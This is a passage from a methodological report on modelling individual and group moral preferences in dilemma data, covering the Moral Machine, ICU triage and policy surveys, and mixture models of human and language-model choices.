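The model also uses the matrix to calculate a character's value by adding the weights of the character's features. This requires fewer parameters, but the model can't represent some opinions. If a female and a male doctor differ only in gender, the difference in their value must be the same as between a female and a male executive. The model therefore can't fit someone who cares about gender among executives but not among doctors, however many answers they give.

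### The norm and the scatter around it

Kim and colleagues assume that the weights of person n come from a multivariate normal distribution:

w_n ~ Normal(m, Σ)

The group norm m contains the average weight on each of the 18 features. The covariance matrix Σ is an 18-by-18 table that describes how people differ from the norm. Each diagonal entry is the variance of one weight, and a larger variance means people disagree more about that feature. If the weight on doctors has a variance of 0.25 (a standard deviation of 0.5), about two thirds of the group have a weight within 0.5 of the norm.

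The entries off the diagonal are covariances, each equal to the correlation between two weights times both standard deviations. Kim and colleagues give the example of infants and pregnant women, arguing that a culture that highly values one should also value the other. Their claim is strictly about two entries of the group norm, whereas a positive covariance means that people who value infants more than others in their group also tend to value pregnant women more.

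With such a correlation, evidence about one weight also informs the estimate of the other. Suppose both weights have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, with a correlation of 0.8. If we learn that a person's weight on infants is 1.5, our best guess for their weight on pregnant women rises from 0.5 to 1.3 (0.5 + 0.8 × 1.0), and the standard deviation for that weight falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Sharing evidence this way could be quite valuable because, with thirteen dilemmas per person, many pairs of features will never come up together.

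But two weights can be correlated even if people see no connection between the two considerations, because people who choose more consistently have larger weights overall. In a group where everybody has the same relative priorities, one person might have weights of 1.0 on infants and 0.6 on doctors, while a more consistent person has 2.0 and 1.2. The two weights would be perfectly correlated across the group, even though its members differ only in consistency. Kim and colleagues don't estimate consistency separately, so some of the covariance in their matrix probably comes from differences in consistency.

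### The joint posterior

The model has to infer everyone's weights, the group norm and the covariance matrix from the same choices. Bayes' rule gives

P(w₁, …, w_N, m, Σ | choices) ∝ [Π_n L_n(w_n) × Normal(w_n | m, Σ)] × P(m | Σ) × P(Σ)

The likelihood L_n(w_n) is higher for weights that better explain person n's answers. The normal density is higher for weights closer to the norm, with distance measured relative to how much people in the group differ. The last two factors are the priors for the norm and the covariance matrix.

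One way to sample from this distribution is to update the unknowns in turn:

1. Draw new weights for each person, given their answers and the current norm and covariance matrix.
2. Draw a new norm, given everyone's current weights.
3. Draw a new covariance matrix, given how those weights scatter around the norm.
4. Repeat until the draws settle down, then keep thousands of them.

Information from one person reaches another only through steps 2 and 3. Label switching does not arise, because there are no interchangeable types.

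Kim and colleagues illustrate the model with 99 randomly chosen respondents from Denmark, who made 1,287 choices. The model has 1,971 unknowns, which is more than the number of choices: 1,782 personal weights, 18 entries in the norm and 171 distinct entries in the covariance matrix. It can still be estimated because the group distribution assigns low probability to most combinations of weights. Kim and colleagues plot the estimated norm and covariance matrix, along with the weights of three Danes, which differ visibly.

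The prior for the norm is a normal distribution centred on zero, so before any data the model favours neither side on any feature. It has the same Σ as the differences between people, which makes it equivalent to adding one imaginary person whose weights are all zero. Given everyone's weights, the best estimate of the norm is their sum divided by N + 1 instead of N. This makes hardly any difference for 99 Danes, but in a sample of four it pulls the estimate a fifth of the way towards zero.

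### A prior for the covariance matrix

For the covariance matrix, Kim and colleagues specify an LKJ prior with parameter η = 2. The name comes from Lewandowski, Kurowicka and Joe, who in 2009 published a method for generating random correlation matrices. The LKJ density of a correlation matrix R is

P(R) ∝ det(R)^(η − 1)

The determinant, det(R), is 1 if all the correlations are zero and approaches 0 as some of the weights become predictable from the others. With η = 1, all correlation matrices are equally plausible, and higher values of η favour weak correlations. For two features and η = 2, the density is proportional to 1 − ρ², so a correlation of 0.8 is 0.36 times as plausible as a correlation of 0. With 18 features and the same η, the prior is much more restrictive because all 153 correlations have to be compatible with one another. Each correlation has a prior standard deviation of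 about 0.22, so it would take strong evidence to infer a correlation of 0.8 between the weights on infants and pregnant women.

A correlation matrix has ones along its diagonal. If we took the specification literally and drew Σ itself from the LKJ prior, every weight would have a variance of exactly 1. The diagonal could then tell us nothing about how much a group disagrees, which is what Kim and colleagues want it to do. The usual solution is to build the covariance matrix from two parts:

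Σ = S R S

Here R is a correlation matrix with an LKJ prior, and S is a diagonal matrix containing the 18 standard deviations. These standard deviations also need a prior, such as the positive half of a normal distribution. Kim and colleagues don't mention one, but their program presumably had one, since they interpret the diagonal as estimated. The omission matters because the standard deviations determine how far the model lets a person's weights depart from the group's.

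### Shrinkage

Suppose a group has a mean weight of 0.5 on youth, with a standard deviation of 0.5. One person has made eight choices, which on their own suggest a weight of 2.0 with a standard error of 1.5. If we treat the errors as normal and consider this weight alone, the best estimate is a weighted average of the two figures:

estimate = a × own estimate + (1 − a) × group mean, where a = τ² / (τ² + s²)

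The model gives the person's own estimate a weight of a = τ² / (τ² + s²), where τ is the group's standard deviation and s is the standard error of the person's estimate. Here a = 0.25 / (0.25 + 2.25) = 0.1. The person's own estimate is 2.0 and the group mean is 0.5, so the combined estimate is 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65. The person's answers suggested a very strong preference for the young, but the model attributes most of the difference from the group mean to chance.

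The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of choices. If the person kept choosing in the same way, so that their own estimate stayed at 2.0, we would get the following results.

| Choices | Standard error | Share of own estimate (a) | Combined estimate | Remaining uncertainty (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 13 | 1.18 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
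| 72 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.37 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.93 | 1.90 | 0.13 |

In this example, the group counts for as much as 72 of the person's own choices. The uncertainty is 0.50 for a stranger from the same group, and a full Moral Machine session of 13 choices reduces it only to 0.46. The numbers are invented, and a session that repeatedly tested the same trade-off would reduce the uncertainty more. Still, the example suggests that after one session, an estimate of someone's personal weights may mostly describe their group.

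An estimate shrinks less toward the group average when the group is more diverse, because an unusual record is more believable in such a group. If the standard deviation were 2.0 instead of 0.5, the same eight choices would give an estimate of about 1.46. The hierarchical model estimates this diversity from the data, whereas someone who gave each person a fixed prior would have to guess it.

Shrinkage also gives a finite estimate for people who never contradict themselves, which is impossible using their answers alone. For example, if a person has faced two choices between saving one young person and one old person, and saved the young person both times, their most probable weight given the group distribution above is about 0.67.

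Shrinkage biases the estimates for people with unusual weights toward the group average. If someone's true weight is 2.0, eight choices will produce an estimate of 0.65 on average. Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate for the group as a whole, but it helps people with unusual weights the least. It also makes a group look more united than it is in a chart of everyone's estimated weights. In the example, people's true weights have a standard deviation of 0.5, but their estimates after eight choices have one of only 0.16. The estimated covariance matrix, not the scatter of the individual estimates, is the right measure of how much a group disagrees.

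### Does the hierarchy improve predictions?

Kim and colleagues compared how well the hierarchical model and three simpler ones predicted choices not used to fit them. They selected 10,000 people who had completed at least one session and kept each person's first 13 answers. From these people they drew samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128, fitted the models to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five.

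| Model | Whose weights? | Weights on | What its gap to another model indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | One set for everyone | 24 characters and circumstances | Gap to benchmark 2: the value of abstract features |
| Benchmark 2 | One set for everyone | 18 features | Gap to the hierarchical model: the value of individual weights |
| Benchmark 3 | A separate set for each person | 18 features | Gap to the hierarchical model: the value of learning from the group |
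| Hierarchical model | A separate set for each person, drawn from a group distribution | 18 features | |

The pooled models and the hierarchical model became more accurate as the sample grew. Benchmark 3 did not improve, since it doesn't use one person's answers to predict another's. The hierarchical model did better than all three benchmarks. Kim and colleagues graph the accuracies but give no percentages in the text, so readers can only estimate the gaps by eye. The smallest sample has only 20 answers to predict. If a model gets about three quarters of them right, the standard error is roughly ten percentage points, though repeating the test with many such samples would reduce it.

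The gap between Benchmark 3 and the hierarchical model is also a little harder to interpret than the table suggests, because Benchmark 3 has neither an estimated norm nor an estimated covariance matrix, and the gap combines the benefits of both. A model with an estimated norm but no correlations would have separated them. Without it, we don't know whether the elaborate covariance matrix helps at all. It might, because a person's first eight dilemmas can easily omit both of those that compare the young with the old. The model can then estimate that person's concern for age only from the norm and the correlations.

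More importantly for the study of moral disagreement, the test treats each sample as a single group, although the people in it came from all over the website. The test therefore doesn't show that knowing somebody's country helps, or that Danes and Americans have different norms. The model can't discover groups, so they have to be specified in advance. Kim and colleagues also don't compare it with a mixture of a few types, which would have given individuals different weights too. The results support using other people's data to learn about an individual, but a latent-class model also does that.

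### How long people take to decide

Response times, which were not used to fit the model, provide another test. In experiments with two options, people usually take longer to choose when the evidence favours neither. If the estimated weights are about right, visitors should take longer over dilemmas in which their own weights favour the two options almost equally.

Kim and colleagues estimated individual weights for 1,727 respondents from the United States, who had made 22,451 judgments. They defined the certainty of a decision as |p − 0.5|, where p is the estimated probability of swerving. Certainty is 0 when both options are equally likely and 0.5 when one option is certain. A probability of 0.09, as in the earlier example with the three elderly pedestrians, gives a certainty of 0.41. On average, people answered faster when certainty was higher.

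This is encouraging, since nothing in the model forces response times to follow the estimated probabilities. But it isn't very specific evidence for the hierarchy, because a pooled model would also give low certainty to dilemmas that most people find hard, and Kim and colleagues don't report how well such a model predicts response times. Some dilemmas may also take longer because they have more characters to look at. Kim's master's thesis from the same project, *A computational model of moral learning for autonomous vehicles*, treats response times as one of three aids to rapid learning, alongside abstract features and the relation between individuals and society.

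### What if the weights are not normally distributed?

Nobody knows real visitors' true weights, so it is hard to tell whether the normal distribution is a good assumption. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (2020) tests this assumption on simulated visitors. One population had normally distributed weights, with a mean and covariance matrix roughly based on the Danish results. Five others had the same mean and covariances but were skewed to different degrees, with unusual people more common on one side of the average than the other. As in the test by Kim and colleagues, each simulated visitor answered 13 dilemmas, eight used for learning and five for testing.

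The study compares three methods. A maximum likelihood model fits each person's weights to that person's answers alone. A hierarchical model combines those answers with a normal group distribution, using the population's true mean and covariance matrix rather than estimates. A neural network learns from the answers of up to 2,000 other people and makes the same prediction for everyone who faces a given dilemma.

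The hierarchical model beat maximum likelihood in all six populations, even the most skewed, so an approximately correct group distribution was better than none. But in the skewed populations, the neural network beat the hierarchical model, although the network used no information about the individuals whose choices it predicted. Fine-tuning the network on a person's own eight answers made no significant difference.

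A method that ignores individual differences can outperform the hierarchical model because eight answers per person provide little individual information, and an error in the assumed shape of the group distribution affects everyone. The hierarchical model was also at a disadvantage because it based its predictions on each person's single most probable set of weights, ignoring the uncertainty around it. According to the study, personal answers should matter more in populations that disagree more. None of its populations consisted of separate types, which would depart more drastically from a normal distribution than skewness does.

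### Consequences, norms and a preference for doing nothing

Researchers can also model quantities other than moral weights hierarchically. *Interindividual differences in the sensitivity for consequences* (Kroneisen and Heck, 2020) does this with the CNI model, which Bertram Gawronski and colleagues introduced in 2017. The model addresses an ambiguity in traditional dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save several. Someone who refuses may be following a rule against killing, or may just prefer not to get involved.

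To tell these apart, the CNI model needs four versions of each dilemma. A moral norm forbids the action in two of them and requires it in the other two. Within each pair, the action does more good than harm in one version and more harm than good in the other. The model assumes that, with probability C, a person does whatever has the better consequences. If not, they follow the norm with probability N. Otherwise, they do nothing with probability I and act with probability 1 − I.

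The probability of acting in each version follows. The last column uses Kroneisen and Heck's group estimates from all their data, which are C = 0.37, N = 0.54 and I = 0.56.

| Norm | Benefits and costs | Probability of acting | With the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids the action | Benefits greater | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.50 |
| Forbids the action | Costs greater | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.13 |
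| Requires the action | Benefits greater | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.84 |
| Requires the action | Costs greater | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.46 |

With the same norm, the two probabilities differ by C. This fits *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of the method, which describes C as the influence of changing the costs and benefits, and N as the influence of changing the norm. The three parameters are easy to misread because N applies only when consequences have not determined the answer. Although N (0.54) is larger than C (0.37) here, norms determine (1 − 0.37) × 0.54, or 34%, of a typical person's answers, slightly fewer than the 37% that consequences determine.

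Kroneisen and Heck give every person their own C, N and I. Since these are probabilities, they use a probit transformation to turn them into numbers that can take any value. For C, the model is

probit(C_n) = μ + β · x_n + δ_n

In this model, μ is the group mean, x_n are person n's scores on personality traits, β are the effects of those traits, and δ_n is the person's remaining deviation. The model therefore shrinks each person's estimate towards the value expected for someone with their personality, instead of towards the same mean for everyone. Each answer still comes from one of several processes, as in a comparison-level mixture, but the probabilities of those processes differ from person to person.

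The first study had 137 participants and the second 249. Each participant completed a 60-item personality questionnaire and answered 12 dilemmas, the four versions of three stories about assisted suicide, torture and an organ transplant. Kroneisen and Heck expected people with high scores for honesty and humility to be more sensitive to norms. In the combined data, N rose from 46% for people one standard deviation below the average on this trait to 58% for those one standard deviation above it. The Bayes factor was 8.4, meaning that the data were 8.4 times as probable if there was a positive effect as if there was none. The first study supported the effect on its own, but the second was inconclusive, with a Bayes factor of 1.3.

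They also expected emotional people to be more sensitive to norms, because an influential theory attributes rule-based moral judgments to immediate emotional reactions. They found no such effect, but emotional people were more sensitive to consequences, with C rising from 33% to 42% over the same range and a Bayes factor of 226. In the combined data, emotional people also had a stronger preference for inaction, at 62% compared with 50%. Kroneisen and Heck tested the link between emotionality and inaction only after a reviewer suggested it. They had also expected conscientiousness to reduce the preference for inaction, but it did not.

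For comparison, Kroneisen and Heck analysed only the three traditional dilemmas, in which a norm forbids an action that would do more good than harm. The effects of honesty and conscientiousness disappeared, and the evidence for an effect of emotionality was weak. They take this as support for separating C, N and I. That seems reasonable, although some effects might have disappeared simply because three answers per person contain less information than twelve.

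The CNI model is controversial. In 2020, Baron and Goodwin rejected it as invalid, criticising its assumptions, its dilemmas and how much the results depend on details of the model. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues replied the same year in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*. Twelve dilemmas may also be too few to study individuals. The original set had 24, and *To kill or not to kill*, a review of such measures, notes that other researchers later doubled it to 48 to make it better suited to this.

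In Kroneisen and Heck's own checks, their model reproduced the average frequencies of the answers well. But in the second study and the combined data, it did not reproduce the covariances, which describe how people's answers to different versions of the dilemmas vary together. A model can get the averages right while misrepresenting individuals, so the covariances are the more important check for a study of individual differences. One possible cause is that people react to the stories themselves, for instance by objecting to torture in every version, and the model has no parameter for this. Another is that people's C, N and I don't vary around a single mean in the way the model assumes.

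## Which moral types have been found in dilemma data?

People's moral weights may cluster around several means instead of varying around one. Chawla and colleagues found a pattern like this when they applied their mixture model to human answers from the Moral Machine. One component, a preference for saving children and pregnant women, accounts for 59% of comparisons. A preference for saving law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, accounts for another 26%, and a third component with no obvious description accounts for the remaining 15%. Researchers who study hospital triage and public policy have also looked for types, usually among people who each answered about a dozen questions, and they tend to settle on three to five.

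### Three components in the human answers

Chawla and colleagues kept only the Moral Machine dilemmas that set one randomly drawn character against another, so the number of victims could not affect the choice. They treated each combination of character and pedestrian signal as a separate item, so an executive crossing on green is a different item from one crossing on red. Twenty characters and three possible signals (green, red or none) make 60 items.

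The model gives each item a score, and a higher score means that people sacrifice that character more readily. A score can grow without limit if people always or never choose the item. To avoid this, Chawla and colleagues kept the largest set of items in which a chain of wins leads from each item to every other. This left 54 items, from which they randomly chose 50. The six items outside this set may be the dog and the cat, each with three signals.

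Each component has its own 50 scores and its own rate of random choice. The prior for the scores is fairly conservative, since a one-standard-deviation difference between two items gives a choice probability of only 0.73. The prior for the random-choice rate has a mean of one half. Chawla and colleagues give the components' shares a Dirichlet process prior, truncated at five components. The first share is a random fraction of the whole, the second is a random fraction of what remains, and so on until the fifth, which is whatever is left.

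The simulations used two settings of this prior. Under one of them, the first three components average 67%, 22% and 7% before any data, which is worryingly close to the shares in the human answers. The votes probably still determine the human estimates, because these are much more precise than the prior. The effective number of components, which is the exponential of the entropy of the shares, illustrates this precision. It is 1 if one component has the whole share and 5 if five components have equal shares. For the human answers it is 2.57, with a 95% interval from 2.48 to 2.67.

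The largest human component ranks the 50 items much as the language model Gemma 4 31B does, protecting children and pregnant women and sacrificing executives and criminals. Their rank correlation is 0.68, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. They put about three-quarters of item pairs in the same order, compared with half for unrelated rankings. Chawla and colleagues call this ordering "vulnerability-protective". They call the 26% component "status-protective" because it saves doctors, executives and the law-abiding at the expense of children and pregnant women. The 15% component has a correlation of about zero with Gemma 4 31B, and they do not interpret it.

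The model mixes over comparisons, so the 59% for protecting the vulnerable and the 26% for protecting the successful are shares of comparisons, not of people. The vote totals don't show whether this split comes from differences between people or from shifts within one person. The same visitor might save a baby in one dilemma because it is helpless and a doctor in another because doctors save lives.

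Tracking who voted would hardly have helped with these dilemmas. They seem to come from the fully random ones, and each session included only one of those, so someone who played a single session gave at most one answer, which can't show whether that person would decide the same way again.

The evidence for the components themselves is also limited. For the language models, Chawla and colleagues found that the mixture predicted held-out pairs of items better than a single ranking in most cases, but they did not run this test on the human votes. In simulations with five true components, the estimated scores correlated at 0.95 with the true ones, but most of the error was in the smallest components, because few answers provide information about them. The 15% component is therefore the least certain of the three.

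That component may also include answers that depend on something outside the model. For example, the vote totals don't record which character the car would hit if it stayed on course, so a visitor who never wants the car to swerve would appear to answer at random.

### Components in language models

The study used seven open-weight language models, which anyone can download, with roughly 7 to 35 billion parameters. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs of items many times, with four versions of the instructions, both orders of each pair and randomly chosen letters as labels. The models also judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two American cities had more inhabitants and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The table gives the effective number of components for the moral task and, for contrast, the city task.

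| Chooser | Moral Machine items | City populations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 (sampler did not converge) | 3.03 |
| Humans | 2.57 | not tested |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Gemma 4 31B is the only model with a single component in the moral task, and that component resembles the dominant human one. Gemma has no counterpart to the human minority component that protects high-status people. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, the estimated number of components is close to the maximum of five, so five may be too few to describe its answers.

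Having several components doesn't make a model more like people. Gemma 3 12B has about two, but neither matches a human component. One favors saving pregnant women and sacrificing babies in strollers, which is hard to connect with any moral outlook. The overall rankings of Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06. Chawla and colleagues point out that the larger model is better aligned, in line with earlier findings that alignment improves with size. But Gemma 4 31B is also a newer generation, so this comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of other changes.

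I would expect models whose choices form the most cycles to show the clearest signs of a mixture, but they did not.

Chawla and colleagues measure cycles as violations of a rule that any single ranking with independent errors must obey: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two win rates. With the prompt and the order held fixed, Gemma 4 31B's win rates fall short of this rule by about 3.3 percentage points more than chance would produce, and GPT-OSS 20B's by about 2.6. The fitted mixture has only one component for Gemma 4 31B and nearly four for GPT-OSS 20B, so something other than a mixture of rankings must produce at least some of the cycles.

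The city task also raises doubt about whether the components reflect values. City populations don't depend on values, but four of the seven language models have two or more components in this task. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver, the 19th largest American city, third in two of its components and 41st in its dominant one. Chawla and colleagues attribute the components in the city task to persistent confusion about particular cities, and those in the moral task to plural values. That interpretation is plausible, but it rests on the subject of the questions, because the fitted model looks the same in both cases. The researchers acknowledge that the components still lack independent validation, for instance from the language models' written reasoning.

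Comparing components can nevertheless show similarities and differences that are missing from the overall rankings. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B share some components even though their overall rankings are dissimilar. Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B have similar overall rankings, but some of their components disagree. A user who asks a question once gets a single draw, so two models that agree on average may still give that user conflicting advice.

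*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* compares averages, which is the more usual approach. It summarises each language model by nine average effects, one each for age, gender, legality and so on, and measures the distance between these nine numbers and the human averages. Suppose 70% of human answers come from a component in which the young are more likely than the old to survive, by 0.8, and 30% from one in which they are less likely, by 0.2. The human average for age is then 0.5. A language model that always answers like the larger component is 0.3 away from this average, while a model with a preference of 0.5 matches it exactly, although it resembles neither component.

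### Clusters of countries

The same problem affects the best-known groups in the Moral Machine data, the three clusters of countries that Awad and colleagues describe. They took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and calculated the nine average effects for each. After rescaling the effects so that each varied equally across countries, they applied hierarchical clustering. Every country starts as its own cluster, and at each step the algorithm merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variation within clusters. This produced three large groups:

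- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, with Scandinavian and English-speaking countries in subgroups of their own.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

Respondents in the Eastern countries had a much weaker preference for the young and for people of higher status, while respondents in the Southern countries had a much stronger one. Southern respondents also had a stronger preference for women and fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets. All three clusters had a similar preference for law-abiding pedestrians.

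These differences do not seem to come only from the method. Awad and colleagues found the same clusters when they kept only people who had relied on the pictures and never opened the written descriptions, so language is an unlikely explanation. Respondents in countries culturally closer to the United States also gave answers more similar to those of US respondents, with a correlation of 0.49. Respondents from collectivist cultures, where respect for older people is a strong norm, favoured the young less. Those from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalking.

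But these clusters group countries rather than people, so countries with the same types of people could end up in different clusters. If the two components in the example above exist everywhere and belong to different people, the average age effect is 0.5 in a country where they split 70 to 30 and 0.3 in a country where they split evenly.

The clustering also weights all countries equally, although their samples ranged from 101 to 448,125 respondents. If 101 people each answer two dilemmas about age, the standard error of the average age effect is about 0.06, which is large enough to change which cluster a borderline country falls into.

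### Profiles with principles fixed in advance

Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023) study individuals in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*. They selected 51,122 Moral Machine respondents who answered all thirteen dilemmas and did not come back for more. They scored each respondent on six ethical principles by the percentage of the respondent's choices that clearly followed each one.

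The dilemma from the beginning of this report, in which three elderly people cross on red in front of a car carrying a man, a woman and a boy, shows how the scoring works. Kuilman and colleagues assume that children are 10 years old, adults 35 and elderly people 60, and that everyone would otherwise live to 85.

| Principle | Rule | Choice that follows it here |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient utilitarianism | Save the most lives, human or animal | Neither: three lives each way |
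| Classical utilitarianism | Save the most human lives | Neither: three lives each way |
| Hedonistic utilitarianism | Save the most years of life | Stay: saves 175 years instead of 75 |
| Agent-centred deontology | Sacrifice the passengers before any pedestrians | Swerve |
| Patient-centred deontology | The same, but if that is impossible, don't swerve | Swerve |
| Contractarian deontology | Save pedestrians who cross legally | Neither: nobody crosses legally |

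Staying on course counts toward a person's score for hedonistic utilitarianism, even if they only wanted to punish jaywalking, while swerving counts toward their scores for two principles. The scores therefore measure how well a person's answers agree with each rule, and different motives can lead to the same profile.

The scores also depend on how often a rule applies, since the percentage seems to include dilemmas in which it doesn't. If legality matters in only three of a person's thirteen dilemmas, someone who always sides with the law-abiding would score only 23% for contractarian deontology. A low score may therefore mean that a person rejects the rule or that they rarely had a chance to follow it.

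The six principles were fixed before the analysis began, so Kuilman and colleagues assigned these profiles rather than discovering them. The principles also ignore gender, fitness and social status, because the ethical theories behind them don't distinguish between people on those grounds. This method therefore could not find the status-protective pattern, however common it was.

Kuilman and colleagues wanted to know how a machine should act when people disagree about ethics, so they converted the scores into seats in a simulated 100-member parliament and compared voting rules. They concluded that the outcome depends heavily on how one formulates the principles, and they recommend settling the formulation before choosing a voting rule.

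### Who should get the last intensive care bed?

A latent-class model can identify types of people only if each person's answers are linked in the data. *Who Gets the Last Bed?* (Street, Street and Flynn, 2021) used linked answers from an online survey of 306 Australians in July 2020. Respondents imagined sitting on a hospital ethics committee during a surge of COVID-19 and had to recommend one of two patients for the last intensive care bed. The other patient would probably die.

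The patients differed in age, occupation, caring responsibilities, previous health and chance of survival with intensive care, which was 5%, 25% or 50%. Street and colleagues constructed 98 pairs of patients and divided them into seven sets, so each respondent made 14 choices. In some pairs the patients were the same age or had the same prognosis, so even respondents with a single overriding concern had to consider something else.

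A pooled model gives a weight of −1.18 to a 5% chance of survival compared with 50%, −0.89 to being 85 compared with 25, and +0.96 to being the parent of a child aged 5 to 12 compared with having no dependants. In this model, having a school-age child slightly more than offsets being sixty years older.

The latent-class model divides the respondents into three classes:

- A survival-first class, with 27% of people, puts by far the most weight on the patient's chance of survival. Being 65 or older and having been in less than very good health also count against a patient.
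- A class with 41% of people considers both survival and youth. Age starts to count against patients at 45, and more so the older they are. This class also favours frontline health workers, and previous health matters only if it was poor.
- The remaining 32% have weights close to zero on nearly everything and seem to choose almost at random.

The survival-first class and the class that also values youth both slightly favour patients with caring responsibilities. But they tended to choose differently between a 25-year-old health worker who cared for an adult and had a 25% chance of survival, and an unemployed 65-year-old who had a small child and a 50% chance. In the survival-first class, 9 of 11 people chose the older patient, while 13 of 17 in the other class chose the younger one. These numbers illustrate the classes but don't independently confirm them, because Street and colleagues used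 the same choices to find the classes.

Most people fit clearly into one class. The median probability of belonging to the most likely class was between 0.96 and 0.99, and nobody's was below 0.5. The classes hardly differed in age, gender, education or caring responsibilities.

The near-random class is the hardest to interpret. After each choice, Street and colleagues asked whether it would have been fairer to allocate the bed at random. People in this class said yes 57% of the time, compared with 21% in the survival-first class and 29% in the class that also values youth. They may be answering randomly because they reject ranking patients and think a lottery is fair. That would be a moral position, but it would appear in the model as an absence of moral weights.

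Other answers suggest that few of them held this position consistently. At the end of the survey, 78 people in the near-random class chose their preferred method of allocating beds. Only three wanted random selection, while 41 wanted the decision left to a senior doctor or official rules. Some people in the class may have found the task too abstract or misunderstood it. The class slightly preferred patients with a 5% chance of survival, and Street and colleagues suspect that some respondents did not realise that a higher number was better. They were not obviously rushing, since the classes took about the same time to finish. The class probably contains several kinds of people whose only common feature is that the patients' characteristics don't predict their choices.

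### Deaths on the road and deaths in a pandemic

In other studies, respondents consider policies that affect how many people die, but do not choose between victims. For a master's thesis, *The Social Acceptance of Automated Driving Systems*, Overakker (2017) asked 510 Dutch adults in the spring of 2017 to vote for or against each of twelve possible futures that included automated vehicles. The futures differed in travel time, emissions, the level of automation, the roads where the vehicles could drive, and the number of deaths from human error, technical failure and deliberate misuse such as hacking.

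In the pooled model, one death from technical failure counts as much as four deaths from human error, and one death from deliberate misuse counts as much as 5.5 deaths from human error. Ratios like these are easier to compare between groups than the weights themselves, because they don't depend on how consistently people choose.

Overakker distinguishes three classes of people, all of which consider deaths caused by automated vehicles worse than deaths from human error, but to different degrees. Automated driving enthusiasts (32%) prefer high levels of automation, yet on average they count one death caused by an automated vehicle as much as three deaths from human error. A central class (52%) resembles the pooled result. The risk-averse class (16%) counts one death from technical failure as much as 5.5 deaths from human error, and one death from deliberate misuse as much as ten.

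A Portuguese study, *Trade-offs during the COVID-19 pandemic*, also found three classes, but with larger differences between them. Its respondents weighed deaths against lost income, education, restrictions on daily life and the risk of poverty. The weights below show how strongly deaths and lost household income count against a policy.

| Outcome | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
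| 150 deaths | −0.47 | −1.31 | −4.15 |
| 250 deaths | −0.55 | −2.64 | −12.47 |
| 20% of household income lost | −0.63 | −0.16 | +0.60 (not distinguishable from zero) |

In class 1, which contains 28% of the sample, losing a fifth of one's household income matters about as much as 250 deaths. In class 2, those deaths matter more than sixteen times as much as the income loss. In class 3, the higher number of deaths has a weight of −12.47, which reduces the odds of choosing a policy by a factor of about 260,000, so people in this class almost never accept that many deaths, whatever else the policy offers.

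Some research on these questions does not look for types. In *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?* (2026), 1,032 South Koreans chose between automated vehicles that differed in features such as whether the car protects its driver or a pedestrian. The analysis lets weights vary continuously across people, much as Kim and colleagues' hierarchical model does. *Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?* (Clark, Leech and colleagues, 2012) used choice experiments to study how people with a stake in the British transplant system think kidneys should be allocated. Stakeholder groups are defined by known roles, so they are not latent classes, and two patients waiting for a kidney may well disagree about who should come first.

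### Which types recur?

More than one study has found a type that puts the best overall outcome first. The survival-first class in Australia is one example. *What Value Do Dutch Citizens Place on Health Interventions*, a study of health policy, found another, a class of 24% of respondents that strongly prefers the largest total health gain. Total gains account for 45% of the importance this class gives to all attributes. The four Dutch classes disagree about which income groups health gains should favour.

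Concern for the young is also common. It is part of the largest human component in the Moral Machine data and of the largest class in the Australian triage study, though in slightly different forms. The Moral Machine component puts children and pregnant women first. The Australian class combines youth with the chance of survival, and that study included no patients under 25. A person who wants to save as many years of life as possible could fit both descriptions.

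The status-protective component is harder to find elsewhere. Its nearest equivalent in the Australian study is the preference for frontline health workers, but people with that preference also favour younger patients. In the Moral Machine component, saving doctors and executives goes together with sacrificing children. People may also favour health workers in a pandemic less for their status than out of gratitude, or because they are useful to other patients. The component could still represent a real type, but so far the evidence for it comes from vote totals on one website.

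Groups that are hard to interpret also appear repeatedly. The British study *What Aspects of Illness Influence Public Preferences for Healthcare Priority Setting?* has five classes. Two share the whole sample's preferences but hold them more strongly, one is indifferent to everything the study varied, and one makes erratic choices. The fifth reverses the usual preferences and favours treating conditions with a late diagnosis, a short life expectancy or a great need for care.

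That reversal could come from people who misread the question, as Street and colleagues suspect some Australians did when they favoured patients with a 5% chance of survival. It could equally come from people who think the worst off should be treated first, a familiar view in medical ethics. Both groups would have the same weights, so to tell them apart researchers would have to ask people to explain their choices or test whether they understood the task.

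## How is the number of types chosen?

Most of these studies report three to five types, but nobody observes that number directly. Researchers fit the model with two types, then three, four and so on, and use a rule to pick one of the fits. Different rules measure different things, so they can lead to different numbers of types from the same data.

### Why the best fit doesn't settle it

Researchers can't choose the number of types just by picking the model that makes the observed choices most probable, because adding a type never lowers the maximum likelihood. A four-type model can always reproduce a three-type model by making two of its types identical. It usually fits a little better even if there are only three types, because the fourth can fit accidental patterns in the sample.

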